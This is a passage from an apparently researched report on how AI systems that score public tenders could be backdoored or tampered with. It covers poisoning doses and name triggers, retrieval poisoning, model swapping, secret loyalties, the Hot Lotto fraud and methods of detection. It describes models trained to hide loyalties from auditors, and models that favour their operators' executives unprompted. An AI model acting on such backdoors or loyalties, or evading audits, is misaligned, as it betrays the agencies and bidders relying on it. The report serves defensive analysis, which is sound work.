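| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

Without a trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and agents trained on clean text never produced it. Poisoning also didn't lower scores on general tests after pretraining, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

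The 32-try figures are relevant to an attacker who can wait for one success among many sessions. An agency would normally score a bid once, so the single-try figures are closer to what a bidder could expect. Even with 32 tries, the backdoor never worked on some requests. If each try had an independent 50.9% chance of success, at least one success in 32 would have been almost certain, but the actual figure was 92.7%.

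The dose was also much larger than 250 documents, at about 500,000 short ones. Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses, mostly with the rare trigger and one training run each. With the full dose, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 20% of requests. This fell to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and was 1.4% with 2,500, a difference they attribute to chance. With 250 documents, the attack failed in every run, whichever trigger they used.

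This is consistent with the earlier result. The 250 gibberish documents were about eight times as long, so they contained nearly as much text as 2,500 of the newer ones. They also taught a simpler behaviour, and the researchers measured it before any later training. Neither study establishes the minimum dose for a harmful backdoor with an ordinary trigger. In the 4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues tested that trigger at only two doses, 250 documents and the full dose.

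Backdoors of this kind may still require poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data, as was previously believed. Every model in the main experiment read the same amount of text, so 500,000 documents were the same share of each model's data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the same 500,000 might be enough if the number of documents matters, but the attacker would need 50 million if the share matters. The results with fewer poisoned documents are too erratic to show which matters. For example, 50,000 documents with the rare trigger gave a 20.8% success rate in a model with 1.7 billion parameters but 0.6% in the smallest model, where they made up a larger share of the text.

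A language model could write the full dose of poisoned documents, about 100 million tokens, for $1,500, assuming a price of $15 per million tokens. Getting the documents into a developer's training data is harder and would cost more.

### When the trigger is a bidder's name

A rare string is a risky trigger for someone who wants to win tenders. The bidder has to include it in the bid, where an evaluator might question it, and the bid then stays on file as evidence. A company's name is in the bid anyway. If the name were the trigger, an ordinary bid would activate the backdoor, and the attacker wouldn't need any further contact with the model.

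The file-path experiment makes this plausible. The trigger worked about as well on paths that weren't in the poisoned data as on paths that were, so the model had evidently learned to respond to a general pattern containing the name. A bidder would need a trigger that worked in varied text, because its name would appear in different sentences in tenders for different services. A street name could also be used to single out a group of benefit claims, and a rival's name could trigger a low score.

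An agency could remove bidders' names before the model scores the bids, although references to past projects may still identify a company. But the agency couldn't remove a name from every file that an AI agent uses to check a bidder's tax record or pay an invoice.

Using a name as the trigger also has disadvantages for the attacker. Anyone who found the planted documents would have an obvious suspect. The attacker has to choose the name before training, and companies merge or change their names. A well-known company already appears in a lot of honest text, which might weaken the association. None of these experiments tested that possibility or put a name in a bid. The trigger was a name within a file path, and the model responded with a computer command rather than a score.

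### The agency's own examples and documents

A ministry that adapts a general model to score tenders might train it on a few thousand past bids and their marks. An attacker who can add to that collection needs far fewer documents. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages with more than 80% success, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, both in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and across sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

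In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most resembles a tender. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score written answers from 1 to 5 and to give high scores to answers containing a trigger. Poisoning 1% of the training examples tripled the attacker's score. An attacker with full control of the training data could raise it from 1.5 to 4.9.

They also tested a weaker attacker, who could supply text but couldn't choose the marks. This attacker put the trigger only in answers good enough to earn top marks on merit. The model still learned to associate the trigger with top marks, and the attacker's scores rose by 20%. In a tender system, a regular bidder could do this without breaking into anything, because its past winning bids may be among the training examples. A model could also learn to favour a frequent winner by accident, so a deliberate attempt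 would be hard to prove. But the attacker in the experiment could supply text for up to a tenth of the training examples, and few bidders submit that large a share of a ministry's past tenders.

Many models look up reference documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Poisoning those documents changes the model's answers without changing its weights. In the *PoisonedRAG* (2024) experiments, planting five texts per target question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts produced the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions. *TRIS* (2026) notes that this attack requires access only to the document collection.

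Here the cost can rise with the number of decisions, because the attacker needs separate texts for each new question. But an agent that checks suppliers might look up the same thing in every tender, such as whether a company has ever abandoned a contract. Five texts could then influence every tender. The attacker can also wait until the ministry has given the model real authority, and pay for the attack only if it is worth it.

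The agency has advantages too. It can restrict the collection to its own records, and it can delete any false document it finds without retraining the model. A collection that includes web pages or files submitted by bidders is much more exposed to tampering.

### What an outsider can't control

Not all text on the web becomes training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much poisoned text would reach the training data if an attacker posted it in comments on other people's websites. The researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found that only 3.4% had comments. They then added poisoned comments to their own copies of such pages and processed them as a developer would. The poisoned text survived extraction from the page 72% of the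 time, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these figures gives each page a 0.13% chance of carrying poison into the training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Getting 500,000 in would take about 385 million pages, and a campaign that size would be hard to hide from website owners. Both page counts are rough estimates, because the researchers tested only one openly published set of filters and posted nothing on real sites.

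Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish but left about two-thirds of the planted claims intact. A false statement in ordinary prose is therefore harder to filter out than the documents in the 250-document experiment, and prose also worked best in the file-path experiment.

An outside attacker doesn't know which pages a developer collected, whether the filters removed the poison, or whether later training erased its effect. If the developer releases the model to the public, the attacker can test the trigger on it, but a ministry's version may have had further training. The ministry may also buy a different model, though one campaign can reach several developers because many of them collect the same pages.

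Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the model. It also argues that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting their material into the training data than by the number of examples they needed. In the payoff formula, most of these difficulties reduce the attack's chance of success, regardless of how much authority the model later receives.

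No experiment described here has shown that an outsider can subtly bias the rulings or tender scores of a frontier model (one of the most advanced). The largest model these researchers poisoned in pretraining had 13 billion parameters, and the largest they took through the full later training had 4 billion. Frontier models are far larger and go through more training. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because attacks in their experiments were more successful on larger models, but they couldn't afford to test this.

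A believable bias is also harder to plant than a malicious command, which is a fixed piece of text. The bias has to suit each bid, for example by adding three points to a weak proposal and none to one that would win anyway. Hu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can plant behaviour that adapts to the case and make it last. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* similarly warns that the 250-document result doesn't show that an attacker could plant a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

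The best evidence on mild bias comes from another experiment by Graf and colleagues, who planted text favouring one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences, one favouring each brand. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred sentence in 71.5% of comparisons after pretraining with 0.1% poison, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction training, the figures were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. Smaller doses of poison left about the same gap, so some of it may be chance. A shift that small could still decide a close tender, but the experiment didn't test how the model scored bids.

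The smallest models in that study kept about 40% of the planted preference after instruction training, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In the file-path experiment, larger models kept more of the backdoor. The studies differ in model size and other ways, so they don't show which trend would hold for a frontier model that scores bids. They suggest that an outsider would currently have a better chance of planting a crude rule, such as full marks for one company, than a slight preference that officials would be less likely to question.

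## What can insiders and suppliers change?

People who run a ministry's AI system, or work for one of its suppliers, face few of the obstacles that an outsider does. One of the best-documented examples of insider tampering predates today's AI models and involved an ordinary computer program whose output was binding because it decided who won the lottery.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

The Multi-State Lottery Association ran games for dozens of American lotteries and supplied the computers that drew the winning numbers. Eddie Tipton, its director of information security, also wrote the program that drew the numbers for several games, including Hot Lotto, according to the Iowa Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, published on FindLaw.

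Each computer was supposed to start by measuring radiation in the surrounding air, as Forgrave explains in *The man who cracked the lottery*. The measurement supplied an unpredictable number, called the seed, which a standard algorithm turned into winning numbers. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so the secrecy of a draw depended entirely on nobody knowing the seed in advance.

Tipton added code that checked the date and time of each draw. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) lists three conditions: the draw had to take place on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year (May 27, November 23 and December 29 in most years), on a Wednesday or Saturday, and after 8 p.m. When all three held, the program built its seed from facts Tipton knew, such as the machine's name and how many numbers the game drew. Otherwise, it worked normally. In an AI model,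 this would be called a backdoor, with the date as its trigger.

The code reduced the possible combinations for the Hot Lotto draw of December 29, 2010 from 10,939,383 to a few hundred, few enough to play them all. Before a rigged draw, Tipton set a test computer to the right date and time, ran the program repeatedly and wrote down the numbers it produced. He gave the first list, for a Colorado draw in November 2005, to his brother Tommy.

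In December 2007 Tipton gave a friend, Robert Rhodes, index cards with numbers for Wisconsin's Megabucks game. Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot and took a single cash payment of $783,257.72 after tax. He told investigators that he had agreed to give Tipton half. Tipton eventually pleaded guilty to a scheme involving seven tickets in five states, according to KERO's *Ex-lottery worker who rigged winnings gets 25 years in prison*. Four of those states lost a total of $2.2 million over six years, as reported in the Associated Press' *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam*. The fifth, Iowa, never paid out on the ticket with the largest prize.

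### Why the outside check missed it

The association submitted its code to an outside firm for verification before Wisconsin used the machines. Years later, an analyst compared the file that the firm should have received with the one on Wisconsin's machines and found that they were different. The ABA Journal, citing an investigator's affidavit, likewise reports that the altered code was installed after a security firm's audit. The audit may have been competent, but it covered a different program from the one the lottery was running.

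Rhodes gave investigators a second-hand account of how Tipton made the switch. In it, Tipton compiled the program on camera while an outside auditor watched online, but still inserted his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the genuine one. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents and used to detect changes, but some kinds are easy to match on purpose. Anyone who later copied the program to another machine also copied Tipton's code.

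His position made all this easier. Wisconsin's lottery staff knew him as the person to call about updates, and he worked on their software in late 2007, shortly before Rhodes won. He sometimes had remote access to the machines. In Iowa, colleagues who were in the room while he adjusted the computers' clocks testified that they relied on his expertise.

Iowa also flipped a coin before each draw to decide which of two computers to use. That protects against someone who tampered with one machine, but not against someone who wrote the program for both.

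### How investigators found Tipton

The winning numbers looked like any others. Tipton gave himself away by trying to collect the largest prize. On December 23, 2010, he bought the winning Hot Lotto ticket at a Des Moines convenience store, where a camera recorded him. The ticket was worth $16.5 million, but the lottery wouldn't pay a prize to someone in his job, so other people had to claim it.

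Almost a year later, a Canadian lawyer called the lottery and said he had bought the ticket, but the clothes he described didn't match the video. In December 2011, lawyers acting for a trust presented the ticket little more than an hour before the deadline. When they wouldn't say who had bought it, the lottery refused to pay, and they withdrew the claim.

The police released the video in October 2014, and an employee of the Maine lottery recognised the voice of Tipton, who had once spent a week in the Maine office doing a security audit.

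A jury convicted Tipton in 2015, although prosecutors wrongly believed he had used a thumb drive to install software that later deleted itself. They couldn't check, because both of Iowa's computers had gone out of service and no longer held any data. Wisconsin had kept its old machines in locked storage without wiping them, a participant in the investigation told A&E. Analysts found Tipton's code on them in January 2016. When they recreated the conditions of four past draws, the machines produced the same winning numbers.

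The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the first conviction in June 2017 because the investigation had taken too long, according to the Associated Press' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017). The ruling made little practical difference because Tipton had already agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge. In August a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

Nearly nine years passed between the first rigged draw and the tip from Maine. In the payoff formula, Tipton's cost C was close to zero, because he was already writing the program as part of his job. His chance of success was high, and the draws took effect automatically. Collecting the money was the hard part, because somebody had to claim each prize, and investigators could easily connect these people to Tipton once they had his name. The prosecutor found one winner, in Oklahoma, by comparing a list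 of jackpots with Tommy Tipton's Facebook friends and phone records.

A contractor that rigs a tender is in a better position because it can collect the money openly, under its own name, for work it really does. It might draw attention by winning too often, but its individual wins wouldn't need the strange explanations that aroused suspicion in Iowa.

Investigators would also find tampering harder to trace in an AI model. An analyst translated Tipton's trick into 21 lines of plain language, but a model's behaviour is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Investigators could still rerun an old tender and compare the scores if the agency had kept the exact weights, instructions and bid. An agency that deletes old versions when it upgrades could not make that comparison, which would leave it in the same position as Iowa.

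The Hot Lotto fraud shows that an insider with a modest salary and no outside backing could control binding results for years. We can't tell from it how common such frauds are, because only the ones that fail become known.

### Changing a sentence instead of a program

Tipton needed to know how to program, but with many AI systems an insider can get a similar effect by editing the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. The edit takes effect immediately and requires no training.

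Two incidents in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, users noticed a line in Grok's instructions telling it to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025) and that code reviewers had missed it (eWeek). Users were able to find the line because xAI let them see Grok's instructions, and the company removed it after they complained.

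The May incident was more serious. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the instructions of the version of Grok that answers posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat published in full, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that somebody had got around its review process, but didn't say who.

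The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, to add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The first of these soon ran into trouble. In July, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison couldn't find that line in the history of the published prompts. He concluded that publishing them manually was inadequate and recommended that xAI automate the process. The outside firm that verified the lottery's code had the same problem, since reviewing one version is of little use when another is running.

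Neither the February nor the May change altered a binding decision, and both were easy to notice. The May instruction affected so many conversations that journalists were writing about it within a day. An employee who wanted to favour one bidder could write a one-sentence instruction that applied only to road maintenance tenders above a certain value. Few people would see its effects, and the employee could delete it after the contract was awarded.

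### Replacing the model after the tests

An insider can also leave the approved model alone and arrange for the agency to use a different one. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this "swapping out" a model. It would work in roughly this way:

1. The developer trains a model, tests it and approves it.
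2. The insider makes a copy and gives it extra training, or a different prompt, so that it favours a particular person or company.
3. The insider changes the system so that requests go to the altered copy.
4. The approved model remains in storage, where it will pass any further test.

According to the note, swapping the model for an altered copy could be much easier than sophisticated data poisoning. The insider does the extra training last, so no later training weakens its effect, and the altered copy never has to pass a test. The insider needs only enough access to change which file the server loads, rather than 250 or 500,000 poisoned documents.

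A Forethought note, which describes itself as rough, suggests that the leading AI companies probably don't reliably prevent this, but it offers no evidence about any particular company. This is an ordinary computer security problem, so better methods for examining models wouldn't solve it. A system can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which is far harder to match than a weak checksum, and refuse to run any model whose fingerprint isn't on an approved list. The protection is only as good as the control over the list and the checking program. If the same administrator manages the model, the list and the logs, that person can still make the change and hide it.

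Unlike a poisoner, an insider can also wait until a valuable tender is open, swap the model for an afternoon and then restore the original. If the model is given more authority after it is built, an insider can therefore gain more, with no added uncertainty about whether the attack will be profitable.

### Secret loyalties

An insider who wants to favour one bid in one tender needs to change the model only narrowly. A model with a secret loyalty could keep serving the same beneficiary in situations the attacker hasn't foreseen. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls this beneficiary the principal and specifies that nobody has told the model's operators, auditors or users about the loyalty. The principal could be a foreign state, a company or an executive of the firm that built the model.

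*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of that paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. It describes loyalties as varying in when they are active (only after a password, for example, or during every conversation) and in what the model does (a fixed action, for example, or whatever it judges most useful to the principal). A procurement model that adds five points to any bid containing a certain phrase is narrow in both respects. A broad loyalty might lead the same model to write tender requirements that suit the principal's company, question that company's rivals more strictly and recommend a friendly inspector.

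Narrow loyalties are much easier to build than broad ones. According to the summary, researchers have trained models with narrow loyalties, but it is an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones.

Both the summary and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* assume, without measuring it, that control of an AI system becomes more valuable as people delegate more to it. This applies most strongly to a broad loyalty, because the attacker doesn't have to repeat the work when a ministry gives the model a new task. A model loyal to someone could still help that person if it were moved to a tax office, where a backdoor that adds points to bids would be useless.

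A model may favour someone without any tampering. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI reportedly said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested whether models favour their bosses. In 5,757 trials, eight leading models advised a fictional company on whether to accept costs now for payoffs later. Their recommendations shifted toward what personally benefited the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to do this.

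The experiment concerned company investments, so it can't establish that a ministry's model would favour the minister. If the model did, its bias would harm the public much as a planted one would. It would also give a guilty insider a good excuse, because an investigator who found that a model consistently helped the head of a department would still have to show that somebody had made it do so.

### When the insider is in charge

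Security measures usually assume that managers watch their staff, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains why the people at the top may be more dangerous. Leaders need other people to carry out their orders, which limits everyday corruption as well as the seizure of a whole state, the paper's subject. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to sign. If AI systems do the work, a leader needs fewer willing people, and systems built to obey that leader won't refuse. The paper warns about both heads of government and executives of AI companies, and about AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader as well as those that are secretly loyal.

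*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives more practical reasons to worry about senior executives and technical leaders at AI companies. They have direct access to the systems that train models, can use versions without the usual safety restrictions, and can bypass security and monitoring requirements. They will also be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over, so they will still have access after most of their colleagues have gone.

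A minister or the head of a procurement agency has some of the same advantages. An engineer who changes a scoring model has to deceive a reviewer, while the head of the agency may be able to choose the reviewer, call the change urgent or classify the reason for it. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend in their summary that AI developers apply strict access controls to executives too.

Leaders may be less dangerous than this suggests. Most couldn't alter a model themselves and would have to involve an engineer, who might talk. A leader also has more to lose than a junior employee and can often get the same result legally, by changing the published criteria. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that installing a sophisticated loyalty would be too difficult for one researcher without a lot of help from AI. But that prediction concerns loyalties that could help someone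 seize power, whereas a leader who wants to rig a tender might only need a compliant administrator to add one sentence.

Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as a risk for an insider who is caught, but a leader who controls the police and prosecutors may not face it. In that case, both d and F in the formula depend on whether anyone outside the leader's control can examine the model.

### Buying the company that makes the machine

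The lottery fraud was also a supply-chain compromise for every state that used the association's equipment. When investigators widened their inquiry in 2015, 37 US states and territories were using its number generators, according to Fortune (2015). Tipton worked for the lotteries' common supplier, so he didn't need a job at each one, and the lotteries installed the machines themselves.

A wealthy attacker can go further and buy the supplier. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped them hide their ownership. Greg Miller revealed the details in The Washington Post in February 2020, drawing on the CIA's classified history of the operation.

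More than 120 countries bought Crypto's equipment over the decades. Its owners had many of the machines built with weaknesses that let American and German codebreakers read the messages. The customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and several military governments in Latin America. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they distrusted the company's ties to the West.

The operation survived several scares. In 1977 the company's chief executive, who knew about the arrangement, dismissed an engineer who had fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, who knew nothing about the scheme, and held him for nine months. Several countries suspended or cancelled their contracts afterwards, but Iran soon resumed buying. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s because they feared exposure, while the CIA carried on until 2018.

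This is strong evidence that heavy reliance on a supplier can make it worthwhile for an attacker to buy that supplier. It also shows that the cost term C can be negative, because Crypto was profitable and foreign governments were in effect paying the agencies that spied on them. Spending on security to make attacks too expensive can't deter an attacker who makes money from the attack itself.

The comparison with AI has limits. Crypto's owners wanted to read messages, not to change decisions. Reading leaves fewer traces than changing a decision, which can lead a losing bidder to complain. Nobody would buy a company to win a few road contracts, but buying Crypto made sense because a great many governments sent their most valuable secrets through its machines. A model developer would become a comparable target if many governments let its models decide equally important matters, and the most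 likely buyer would be a state. A buyer might also need much less than the whole company, such as one engineer who can alter updates.

### An AI tool with an extra instruction

In July 2025 someone inserted an unauthorized prompt into Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers, through the public site where Amazon keeps the tool's code, and it reached users through the official product. The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files and the resources in their cloud accounts. In its security bulletin, Amazon traced the break-in to an access token with broader permissions than it needed.

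Amazon included the prompt in version 1.84.0, which it released on July 17. Programmers had installed the tool nearly a million times, counting all versions. Security researchers reported the problem on July 23, and Amazon withdrew the version and issued a clean one. A mistake in the attacker's code had kept the prompt from running, and Amazon said no customer lost anything. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to embarrass Amazon over its security.

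Six days is a poor guide to how long real tampering would last, because an attacker who wanted money would have written an instruction that was harder to notice. The case is better evidence of how far tampering can spread. The attacker broke into one project, and Amazon's normal release process sent the bad version to customers. Those who installed updates promptly, as standard advice recommends, received it first.

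### Many agencies, one base model

A package like Amazon's affects the people who install it, while a base model, the general model that developers adapt for particular jobs, can affect every product built on it. Two ministries may buy tender software from two companies without knowing that both companies started from the same base model.

As with a single shared system, the attacker needs only one attack to gain from every agency the backdoor reaches. Here the backdoor must also survive each company's further training, but even a low chance of survival can make the attack worthwhile.

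Suppose each of the 20 cities in the invented example now adapts the same base model and lets its adapted model's scores decide the outcome. The attacker has a 50% chance of corrupting the base model. If the attack succeeds, the backdoor survives in a fifth of the cities, or four on average, and each of those is worth €375,000 in profit. The expected gain is €750,000 before costs and €630,000 after costs, compared with €67,500 after costs for the same attack on one city's model. The attacker could spend ten times as much on the attack, €600,000, and still expect to make €90,000.

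The invented supplier might not be able to buy access to a base model even for €600,000. Large developers can afford better security than a small city can, which is a good reason to use their models. Sharing a model also gives defenders more chances to catch an attacker. If each of the 20 cities had an independent 20% chance of catching the attacker, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did, and the developer could then correct the model for all of them. But this works only if the city that finds the problem checks whether it extends beyond its own version and tells the others. A city that blames its own training data might fix its model without warning anyone.

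The risk also depends on how the cities obtain the model. If they all send their bids to a service that the developer runs, an insider there can change every city's results at once and reverse the change the same evening. If each city keeps its own copy, a bad update spreads only as fast as the cities install it, and the old copies remain available for comparison. But 20 sets of local administrators can then tamper with the copies, and some cities will be slow to install security fixes.

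*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also recommends having models from different developers check each other. According to the essay, this would fail if one actor compromised every leading company, or if one company's models became so much better that no others could check them. It describes the second scenario as more likely than not.

Public agencies could lose this protection sooner if they unknowingly buy products that share a base model. An agency that relies on a second opinion therefore needs to know which base model and version each supplier uses.

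## Would testers or human reviewers notice the tampering?

An agency can look for tampering by examining the model or by having people check its decisions. If testers find a backdoor before the model is used, the attack fails, which lowers p in the payoff formula. If someone finds it later, the agency can stop the losses and investigators may identify the attacker, which raises d. Researchers have measured how often several methods find tampering, but mostly in models they had altered themselves.

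### Testing the model's behaviour

Behavioural testing means giving a model inputs and examining its outputs. An agency can do this even if it rents access to the model and never sees the weights. But a backdoor stays hidden unless a test contains the trigger. If one bid in 10,000 contained the trigger, a tester who tried 1,000 random bids would have a 9.5% chance of including it, and would need about 30,000 bids for a 95% chance. If the trigger were an odd phrase that no honest bidder would write, random testing would almost never find it.

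Testers therefore need some idea of what to look for. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to have a narrow secret loyalty to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act in about 70% of conversations. In other kinds of conversation, they almost always behaved like normal assistants.

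The researchers then tried five ways of getting each model to reveal the loyalty, such as asking directly or writing the start of an answer for the model to continue. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never exposed it, even when they were also told what kind of conversation activated it. When they knew which politician to ask about, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers, depending on the model, and no other technique did better than 13%.

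Those rates are low, but the 17% was five revealing answers out of 30, which would be enough for an auditor to justify an investigation. The original models, without the extra training, gave none. In three further models, which the researchers trained on a smaller share of poisoned data, at most one answer in 30 revealed the loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. It couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals until it had both the politician's name and the activating condition. Even then, the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, so one such answer was weak evidence of tampering. Comparing answers about different politicians was more useful. The 7-billion-parameter model showed loyalty to the right one in 18% of answers and to four others in 4% to 8%.

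A procurement agency could make this kind of comparison more easily, by having the model score the same bid under different company names. It already has a list of bidders, and it gets a number instead of a conversation that someone has to interpret. Suppose a bid's score has a standard deviation of four points between runs, and the model adds three points for a favoured company. About 28 runs per name would then give the agency an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the usual 5% significance level, two or three of every 50 honest bidders would also stand out by chance, so the agency would have to retest every bidder that did. The test would still miss a backdoor triggered by something other than the name, such as a phrase in the delivery schedule.

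### Looking inside the model

Testers who have the weights can also inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. For example, they can train a probe, a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that, given one triggered and one normal case from a deliberately backdoored model, picked out the triggered one more than 99% of the time. Some worked even though their training examples didn't contain the trigger. An agency might run a probe continuously and send suspicious cases to an official, but these results come from controlled experiments, not from a model that scores bids.

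If investigators already know the trigger, inspecting a model's internal features can help them understand the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features distinguished triggered inputs from others almost perfectly, and suppressing some features stopped the switch. The features that best detected the trigger weren't necessarily the ones that controlled the behaviour.

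The strongest broad result so far on finding an unknown trigger comes from a scanner that Microsoft described in February 2026. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it works in three steps:

1. The scanner gives the model the special markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of the data used to poison them, often including the trigger.
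2. It extracts short pieces of text from these fragments as possible triggers.
3. It ranks each piece by how strongly it affects the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the input and makes its output unusually predictable, and part of a trigger often works nearly as well as the whole.

People can run the scanner without knowing the trigger or what the backdoor does. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of them. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

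An agency that rents a model can't run the scanner itself, because the scanner needs the model's files. Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that gives one company full marks fits that description better than one that adds a few points to whatever score the bid would otherwise get. In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write various kinds of insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

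*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looked for triggers in a model's weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the method's top candidate from the whole vocabulary was part of the real trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter. One of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and a score based on comparing two models made that text stand out. Attackers who know how a detection method works can sometimes design a backdoor that it misses, so success rates on ordinary backdoors probably overstate how well these tools would work against a careful attacker.

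### The theoretical limit

Better tools are not guaranteed to find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that it can use to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. The company could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

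Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible in two settings. Both proofs assume that testers have only a feasible amount of computing time, meaning time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

**Testers who can only use the model.** A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Even testers who can query both the original and altered versions can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, because the backdoor checks for a signature that only the key holder can produce.

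For two types of simple model, testers can't feasibly tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with the complete weights and training data. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training and otherwise follows the prescribed method. The proof for one type assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, can't be solved in feasible time. The proof for the other assumes the same about problems that involve finding a hidden pattern in random data.

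These are standard assumptions in cryptography. The stronger result shows that a clean inspection can't always rule out a backdoor, however skilled the inspectors are. It doesn't cover the far more complex networks behind today's language models, so it doesn't prove that inspecting them is hopeless.

The attacker in these proofs controls training, as a supplier or an insider might. An outsider who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor can't have this kind of protection if the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. The model must then learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with full access and the same number of examples can learn it too by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn,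 it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

The examples are hard for an agency to get. They must be inputs known to activate the backdoor, and those usually come from adversarial testing or from an investigation after something has gone wrong. Kaneko's result is therefore more helpful to a ministry that has already found suspicious awards than to one deciding whether to buy a model.

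Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The customer could supply the random numbers used in training and require a mathematical proof that the trainer carried out the agreed procedure. Such proofs take much more computing than the training, and they help only if the customer knows exactly what procedure it wants, which a ministry that hires a supplier for its expertise usually doesn't. The customer could also add random noise to each input before it reaches the model, which can disrupt a signal hidden in small details. A tender system might round prices for the same reason. This works only if the customer has a good idea of how large the attacker's changes are.

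### Screening the training data

Anyone with the training data can search it directly for poisoned conversations. Lamerton and Roger gave a small commercial language model 100 randomly chosen training conversations at a time and asked it to rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then checked how many of the conversations with the highest rating were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the training data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
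|---|---|---|
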